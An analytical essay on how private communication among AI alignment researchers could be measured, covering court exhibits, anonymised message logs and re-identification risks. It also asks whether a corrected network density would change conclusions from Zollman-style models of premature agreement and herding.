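Courts sometimes publish messages that organisations would otherwise keep private. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, and the exhibits include emails from its early years among Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The emails add almost nothing to a map of who is connected to whom, because OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 had already named all four, but they show much of what the four discussed, including a 2017 dispute over who would control the company.

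The text of an email can also reveal contact that took place elsewhere. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, who worked with Musk, wrote to him about a conversation she had just had with Brockman and Sutskever. A log of senders and recipients would show her email to Musk but not that conversation.

In these exhibits, private messages mostly follow public ties, but the way lawyers choose documents would produce that result anyway. Lawyers look for messages among the people in the dispute, and each side files the ones that help its case. Friendly technical exchanges between junior researchers are unlikely to appear, even if thousands exist. An exhibit can confirm that two people were in touch, but the absence of a pair doesn't show that they weren't, so no one can calculate density from exhibits. An analyst could check what share of the confirmed ties also appear in public records, but that rate would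 apply only to people prominent enough to feature in a lawsuit.

### What a consenting organisation could release

An organisation could instead release a log of who messaged whom and when, without the text and with a code in place of each name. The email studies used similar data. Kossinets and Watts received the time, sender and recipients of each message, with identities encrypted. They could tell that two students took the same class, but not which class. The consulting company removed names, subject lines, group emails and messages to outsiders before giving Wuchty and Uzzi its data, and told them that everyone on its email system had given written consent. For a second dataset, of business students' emails, an independent person at the university removed the identities, and nobody asked the students for consent.

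Codes protect people much less in a field where many members know one another. Anyone who has kept a colleague's email knows when it was sent. If an organisation's staff send 200 messages at random times over a ten-hour day, and the log gives times to the minute, there is a 72 percent chance that no other message went out in the same minute as that email. Someone who has both the email and the log can then identify the colleague's code and see the codes of everyone else the colleague wrote to. Public records help to identify those people too, since someone with an unusual set of co-authors may have an equally unusual set of contacts in the log.

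Reply times can indicate what kind of relationship two people have, even in a log without message text. Wuchty and Uzzi found that managers replied to friends after 6.8 hours on average, to professional contacts after 10.8 hours, and to people they had not named as contacts after 49.2 hours. A reader who had worked out which code stood for which person could therefore guess who was friends with whom.

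Employees at any AI company might also fear that their employer would use a research log in a leak investigation, because OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved their contact with outsiders. The organisation could promise not to use the log that way and let a university hold the key to the codes. Deleting the key would be safer than a promise, because a court can order an organisation to hand over data it still has.

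Requiring consent shrinks the data quickly because each message needs consent from at least two people. If 80 of 100 staff agree, the log can cover only 64 percent of pairs. People outside the organisation have not consented, and both workplace survey studies left out messages to them. In alignment, that would remove the ties between companies, universities and non-profits, which may be the ones public records miss most often. Two participating organisations could recover the ties between their consenting members if a third party gave each person the same code in both logs.

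A short programme may be easier to study than a company. *Trust then talk or talk then trust?* (2025) recorded the sender, receiver and time of more than 6,000 emails during an organisational exercise and surveyed the participants. A fellowship for new alignment researchers could collect the same data from one cohort's workspace, and applicants would know about the study before they joined.

The simplest protection is to release less detail. Yearly totals would defeat the attack that relies on the time of one email, though a person with very many contacts might still stand out. The organisation could also add and remove ties at random and publish the rates. Suppose 100 staff have 500 real ties, and the released network keeps 90 percent of them and adds false ties to 5 percent of the other pairs. It would contain about 672 ties, each with a 67 percent chance of being real. An analyst who knows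 both rates could still estimate the true density, but patterns such as clustering would be harder to recover.

An analyst can find out whether private messages connect the same people as public records without seeing the network. The organisation, or a third party it trusts, could match the messages with papers, thank-you notes and forum replies while the names were still attached, then release only counts of pairs. The table shows invented counts for 100 people in ten teams of ten.

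| Pairs | Messages and a public tie | Messages only | Public tie only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same team | 200 | 150 | 20 | 80 |
| In different teams | 30 | 120 | 10 | 4,340 |

Here public records show 57 percent of the private ties within teams but only 20 percent of those between teams. As a result, 85 percent of public ties fall within a team, compared with 70 percent of ties in the messages. The organisation could show that public records exaggerate how separate the teams are by releasing just eight numbers, and it could round each to the nearest ten to make it harder to learn anything about a particular pair.

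## Would a corrected figure change conclusions about premature agreement?

If private messages added many ties to the public map, the field would be denser than it looks. The extra density matters largely because of a model in which densely connected scientists sometimes agree too early on a wrong answer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted this model from work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

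### How a group can lose a good idea by sharing results

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) starts with four medical researchers who can use an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, or a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each uses the treatment that looks best to them, so only two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get disappointing results, of a kind that would be 1.5 times as likely if it were worse.

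When all four researchers share these results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and they learn nothing about it from using the old one, so the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such results is 16 percent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of them, that person's estimate would have stayed at about 56 percent, and the trials would have continued.

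The full model repeats the same steps with larger groups:

1. Each person starts with a random belief about whether the new option is better.
2. Each person picks the option that looks better and tries it many times.
3. Each person sees their own results and those of everyone they have a tie to.
4. Each person updates their belief by Bayes' rule and chooses again.

A run ends when everyone has abandoned the new option or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that it is better.

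Zollman ran this 10,000 times on each of several networks. In a cycle, people form a ring and each has ties only to their two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one person also has ties to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone has ties to everyone else. Zollman plotted the success rates and speeds, but warned against taking the exact rates too seriously because they depend on the payoffs. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later gave figures for the cycle and the complete network with 100 people.

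| Network | Reliability in Zollman's small groups | Speed in Zollman's small groups | With 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Highest | Slowest | 100% correct, after 1,977 rounds on average |
| Wheel | In between | In between | No figure given |
| Complete | Lowest | Fastest | 99.12% correct, after 20 rounds on average |

Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and clustering was the only other measure that improved the prediction. Sparser networks did better because an unlucky batch of results doesn't reach everybody at once, so somebody usually keeps experimenting.

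We can work out roughly how often a complete network fails. Everyone in it sees the same results, so the group gives up on the new option only when the evidence outweighs the belief of its most optimistic member. If that person starts with a belief m above one half, the chance of this happening to an option that really is better is at most (1 − m) / m. Averaging over random starting beliefs for N people gives:

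chance of failure ≤ (1 − 0.5ᴺ⁻¹) / (N − 1)

That is 19 percent for six people, 11 percent for ten and 1 percent for 100. The last figure is close to the 0.88 percent that Rosenstock and colleagues found.

### Hard problems and small groups

In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeds 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues varied that difference, running at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. For ten people who each make 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51 percent of the time. When the new option succeeded 52.5 percent of the time or more, the cycle had no advantage.

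The advantage of sparse networks depends on how often a batch of results misleads. When the new option succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 trials make it look worse than the old one. That share falls to about 25 percent at a success rate of 51 percent and about 5 percent at 52.5 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues found that smaller batches, which mislead more often, increased the advantage of sparse networks. Larger groups reduced it because they collect so much data that they nearly always get the right answer.

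Zollman wrote in 2007 that the ranking of the three networks held for any setting of the payoffs. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, but they could detect no difference between the networks over much of the range they tested. They concluded that people should worry somewhat less about the effect in real communities, since nobody knows which settings describe them. They also pointed out that there are better ways to protect an unpopular theory than withholding data, such as having a few stubborn researchers keep testing it or setting a rule for how much evidence the group needs before rejecting a theory.

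Zollman (2025), in the review *Beliefs and Social Networks*, cites Rosenstock and colleagues and now accepts that diversity of opinion has little benefit on easy problems. He still defends the effect on hard problems, where several laboratory experiments have found that limiting information can improve a group's search.

Even on hard problems, sparse communication is only one way to keep a group exploring several ideas. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that extreme starting beliefs have the same effect, but that a group with both sparse communication and extreme beliefs may never agree on the truth. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compared density with group size, prior beliefs, learning methods and weak ties, and found that greater accuracy often requires a lot of resources. *Theory-choice, transient diversity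 and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, which uses a model with a different structure, found that diversity was associated with success only under specific conditions.

*The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) offers a separate argument against dense communication. In its model, people with many contacts leave the experimenting to others, so a well-connected group may produce less new knowledge while spreading existing knowledge better. The main version of the model measures connectivity by the average number of contacts per person (mean degree), so a funder worried about this free-riding would want to know mean degree rather than density.

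### A sparse public map and a dense corrected one

Suppose ten researchers are choosing between an established method for overseeing AI systems and a new one. Their public replies form a ring of ten ties, which is Zollman's cycle and has a density of 0.22. Their private documents show that all ten share results with one another, so the corrected figure describes the complete network, with 45 ties and a density of 1.

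| Success rate of the better method (the other succeeds 50% of the time) | Change in predicted reliability after the correction |
|---|---|
| 50.1% | Down, by at most about 11 points |
| 51% | Down, by less than 2 points |
| 52.5% or more | No detectable change |

The table assumes 1,000 trials per person per round. With smaller batches, the drop still can't exceed 11 points, because the failure formula implies that a complete network of ten succeeds at least 89 percent of the time. In every row, the corrected map also implies that the group will agree sooner, so a density error affects predictions about speed over a much wider range than it affects predictions about accuracy.

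For a field of 500 researchers, the formula gives a maximum loss of accuracy of 0.2 points, even if the correction changes the map from a ring to a complete network. The corrections discussed earlier change density by only a percentage point or two. In this model, then, no plausible correction would support the claim that alignment as a whole is likely to settle on a wrong answer because its network is too dense. This conclusion does not extend to a group of ten people working on one narrow question.

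These limits assume that starting beliefs vary widely. Large groups in the model are safe partly because somebody nearly always starts out almost certain that the new option is better. If the most optimistic of ten researchers starts with only 60 percent confidence, the chance that a complete network abandons the better option can be as high as 67 percent. Alignment researchers who trained in the same programmes and read the same forum may well start with similar beliefs, though nobody seems to have measured this. How much their opinions differed at the start could matter more than the exact density of their communication.

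Correcting the map can also improve the predicted outcome. Take the eight people who wrote papers in two separate groups of four. If the public map were complete, each group would find the better option about 71 percent of the time, and both would find it only about half the time. If private messages joined all eight into one complete network, they would all find it about 86 percent of the time. The denser network does better because results can reach a group that had given up.

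Merging the groups loses something even here, because if they stay separate, the chance that at least one ends up with the better option is about 91 percent. Whether the merger is good depends on whether the field needs everyone to agree or just needs the better option to survive.

So an analyst has to know which ties are missing as well as how many. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports simulations of the same kind in which false beliefs lasted longer in some networks than in others with equal overall connectivity.

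### What passes along a tie

In Zollman's model, linked scientists share experimental results, which everyone interprets in the same way. *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake* also links two scientists when they exchange empirical results. But a private comment on a draft may contain a counterexample, an unsupported opinion or polite agreement with someone senior. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes the evidence in models like Zollman's as providing "at least a very limited notion" of argument.

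The difference can decide the outcome even when density doesn't change. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated 24 people in a complete network choosing between two theories of combustion. The evidence favoured phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, for the first 80 rounds, and then favoured oxygen. Only four people got clear evidence of the change, while the other 20 got very weak evidence.

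When the 20 simulated people told one another how strongly they favoured each theory, they came to favour oxygen. When they shared only the estimates they would make under each theory, they did not become confident in oxygen within the 600 rounds, and they moved towards it more slowly than with no communication. Density was 1 throughout. Passing on verdicts helped in this simulation because the well-informed people were right. Verdicts from confident people who were wrong would presumably spread just as well, though Hallgren and colleagues did not test this.

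In *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, Angere and Olsson (2017) modelled networks of 25 people who tell one another only whether they think a claim is true. Without restrictions, more communication made the group worse. On average, people's confidence in the truth rose about five times as much with no communication as with full communication. Angere and Olsson attribute this to communication making people's judgements less independent. They think part of the harm comes from people repeating opinions for which they have no new evidence.

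They then let people repeat an opinion only after a new result from their own investigation had supported it. With that rule, adding ties never lowered the group's average accuracy. But the majority's verdict was still usually most reliable when people didn't communicate, so whether dense communication harms a group depends partly on whether the analyst scores individual beliefs or a vote.

An experiment shows even more directly why density is not enough. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) paid 1,040 people to guess which of two states was true. Subjects guessed one at a time in groups of 40, using a private clue and some of the earlier guesses. Each person had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier guess in sparse networks and a 75 percent chance in dense ones.

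Someone using only their private clue would be right 69.2 percent of the time. The last eight people in each sequence beat that by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks but only 4.1 in dense ones. Dasaratha and He attribute the gap to people treating the guesses they see as independent, although many of those guesses follow the same few early ones. Dense networks helped people near the start of the sequence, and across all 40 people density made no significant difference to accuracy.

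In a second version, the first 32 people guessed without seeing anyone else's answer. The last eight then did better in dense networks, with 72.5 percent correct compared with 68.2 percent in sparser ones. If an analyst learned that alignment researchers see three times as many of their colleagues' judgements as the public record shows, these figures would suggest accuracy about 4.6 points lower if the colleagues had been following one another, and about 4.3 points higher if they had thought independently. The analyst would therefore need to know how the colleagues formed their judgements as well as the corrected density.

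### Does private exchange speed agreement or catch errors?

Angere and Olsson give the clearest argument that dense communication speeds agreement. If most of a group starts out slightly wrong, a dense network can lead the rest to adopt the same error. They also describe how people who hear many wrong opinions may start to distrust their own correct results.

An example in Zollman's 2025 review illustrates how fully rational people can herd too. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You draw two blue and one red, but the first person has already announced red. That person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so your combined draws are evenly split or favour red, and you should say red as well. Everyone after you hears two people say red, though your marbles pointed to blue. If you had announced your marbles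 instead of your conclusion, the others could have used that evidence.

A private comment that says only "this won't work" shares a conclusion, like the announcement, while one that explains why shares the evidence behind it, like the marbles. Readers of alignment drafts who worry that they won't be invited back also have a reason to defer.

In defending private drafts on LessWrong, Thrasymachus made the opposite case, that well-chosen critics catch mistakes before publication. Angere and Olsson similarly advise scholars to publish only what they consider practically certain, and private review is one way to reach that certainty. Zollman's review cites models by AnneMarie Borg and colleagues in which the value of communication depends on whether scientists share arguments against their own current position.

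Private comments may be franker as well. Mohseni and Williams (2019) model people whose public statements reflect both their beliefs and a wish to conform. If that wish is weaker in a document with five readers, the comments there are better evidence of what people think. But if authors leave out the objections they reject, as Wei Dai noticed, someone who reads only the published texts could think researchers agree when they actually argue a lot.

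People seem to have used the drafts Dai described more to criticise each other than just to announce opinions, but workspaces inside AI companies, where a manager may be reading, could be quite different. An analyst could learn more by classifying a few hundred private comments, with the writers' permission, as new evidence, criticism with reasons, or bare approval or disapproval.

### Which claims about herding depend on density?

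| Claim about alignment research | How much a corrected density would help | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An idea can reach most of the field quickly | A good deal, together with path length | How often people pass ideas on |
| A small group may drop a good approach to a hard problem too soon | Somewhat | Whether anyone would keep working on it regardless, and how hard the approaches are to tell apart |
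| The whole field is likely to be wrong because it is so dense | Very little | How varied people's starting beliefs were |
| Researchers defer to a few prominent people | Very little | Who has the most ties, and who changed their mind after hearing from whom |
| Many researchers' agreement is strong evidence | None by itself | Whether they reached their judgements independently |

The claim about prominent people depends on how unevenly ties are spread. In models where people repeatedly average their contacts' opinions, the group's view leans towards the first guesses of its best-connected members, and two experiments that Zollman's review cites found the same bias. A density figure doesn't measure this unevenness, because a network with one hub can have as many ties as one where everybody has the same number.

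Independence matters most when a funder counts endorsements. If 20 reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average judgement is about as accurate as that of three independent reviewers, and adding another 20 barely helps. Measuring that correlation doesn't require a map of the field. Authors could ask readers of a private draft to estimate how likely its main claim is to be true, once before reading anyone else's comments and again afterwards. They could then see how far readers agreed before the discussion and how much readers changed their minds after it. Once it became clear which claims were right, they could also check whether those changes were towards the truth.
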